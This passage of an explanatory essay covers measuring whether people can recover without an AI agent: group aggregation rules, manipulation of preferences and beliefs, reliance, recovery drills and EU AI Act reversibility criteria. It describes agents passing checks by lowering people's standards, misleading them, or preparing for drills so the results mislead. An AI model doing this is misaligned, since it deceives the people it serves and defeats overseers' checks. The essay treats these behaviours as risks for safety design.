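When the assistant maximized the combined empowerment of both people, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and did not change significantly in the rest. The user collected less reward, and Yang and colleagues found no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

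The choice of rule can change what the agent does. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent has to leave a doll somewhere for the next user, who may come in through any of several doors. If it considers the average user, it leaves the doll near most of the doors. If it considers the worst case, it minimizes the longest walk. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make the walk longer for somebody.

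The safest rule for recovery is probably to calculate $R_H$ separately for each group and require every group to pass. Under this rule, a printed list would not be enough if one volunteer is blind and runs the library alone on Mondays. People who could never have recovered by themselves don't get a veto, because the check compares how they fare with how they would fare if the agent did nothing.

### Changing what people want or believe

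The check depends on what people would accept, so an agent could pass it by lowering their standards. If the robot convinced the volunteers that visitors were happy to wait a week for a book, the second plan in the library would pass too. Designers can reduce this risk by fixing the set of acceptable states before the agent starts work and letting people revise it without the agent's advice. Heitzig and Potham avoid much of the problem by counting many possible goals regardless of what people currently want, so the agent doesn't improve its score by talking someone out of a goal.

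People's beliefs are harder to protect. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped those people attain more goals. They suggest also penalizing the robot for the gap between how people expect each other to behave and what its own model predicts. Nayebi forbids the agent from saying anything false and relies on the low-impact aim to block true statements that steer people towards something irreversible.

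Some evidence indicates that this concern already applies to ordinary assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations, found meaningful potential for disempowerment in how people use current systems. It suggests that training for users' short-term satisfaction may encourage behavior that disempowers them in the long run.

### Help that leaves people reliant

Even an accurate score for what people can do today is weak evidence of what they will be able to do next year. If the minimum score were 0.9, the bus company's planners would pass the human-side check on the day they handed over their work but fail it six months later.

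A designer can extend the check to future states. The agent would predict the state of the company six months into the plan, assume that the agent itself is switched off then, and calculate $R_H$ from there. The handover would then fail the check on the first day unless the company found a way to keep its planners in practice. The agent couldn't force the managers to do that, but it could decline to take over the whole job.

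Another approach is to divide the work differently. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that completes a person's text only as far as it is predictable. The assistant is trained on the longest completions to which another language model assigns a high enough probability, so it writes routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person. This should keep people in practice at making decisions, but they would get less practice at routine code, which matters if they ever have to repair the program without help.

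### Recovery drills

The scores above all depend on estimates of what people can do, which a drill would measure more directly. In a drill, the organization switches the agent off, revokes its access, and times how long the staff take to restore acceptable service. Hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail, and IT departments test whether they can restore data from backups. The Polish clinics unintentionally ran something close to such a drill by using their AI tool only on some days.

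One successful drill proves little. If drills are independent, a team has to succeed 29 times in a row before its managers can be 95 percent confident its true success rate is at least 90 percent. At one drill a month, that takes almost two and a half years, and by then much of the staff may have changed. Drills are better suited to correcting a model. If the volunteers need nine days to do what the model predicted would take two, the designer knows the model is too optimistic.

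A drill also tests the current situation, but a check has to evaluate an action before the agent takes it. The library could test a new arrangement in advance by rearranging one room, switching the robot off and asking the volunteers to find 50 books. This wouldn't work for changes that an organization can't try on a small scale, and no organization should test recovery from serious injuries this way, because it would have to injure people to do so.

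The agent shouldn't know in advance when a drill will happen. An agent whose reward depends on drill results has a reason to prepare for them, for example by printing an up-to-date list the evening before. Such preparation can make the result misleading even if the agent hides nothing. Surprise drills are more disruptive, though, and a bus company can't strand passengers to test whether anyone can still write a roster. It could instead have its planners write next month's rosters by hand and compare them with the agent's.

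Drills have the further advantage of giving people practice, so they can slow the loss of skill that they measure.

### How European law treats reversibility

Article 7(2) of the European Union's AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. One criterion, as myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)* reproduces it, is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. The criterion does not specify who must have those solutions, so an outcome that only the AI system could reverse might count as easily reversible.

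The same criterion makes an exception for outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, which never count as easily reversible, whatever technical solutions exist. A reachability penalty for such harm could shrink as the system got better at repairing it, but the legal classification wouldn't change.

Article 7(2) lists dependence and imbalance of power separately from reversibility, so a system can cause concern on those grounds even if its outcomes are easy to reverse. Both terms are narrower here than in the cases above. Dependence means people's reliance on an outcome, particularly when they can't reasonably opt out of it, such as when someone needs a decision on a loan. Imbalance of power refers mainly to people's position relative to the organization that uses the system. Neither criterion directly covers a bank that can no longer assess loans without its AI system.
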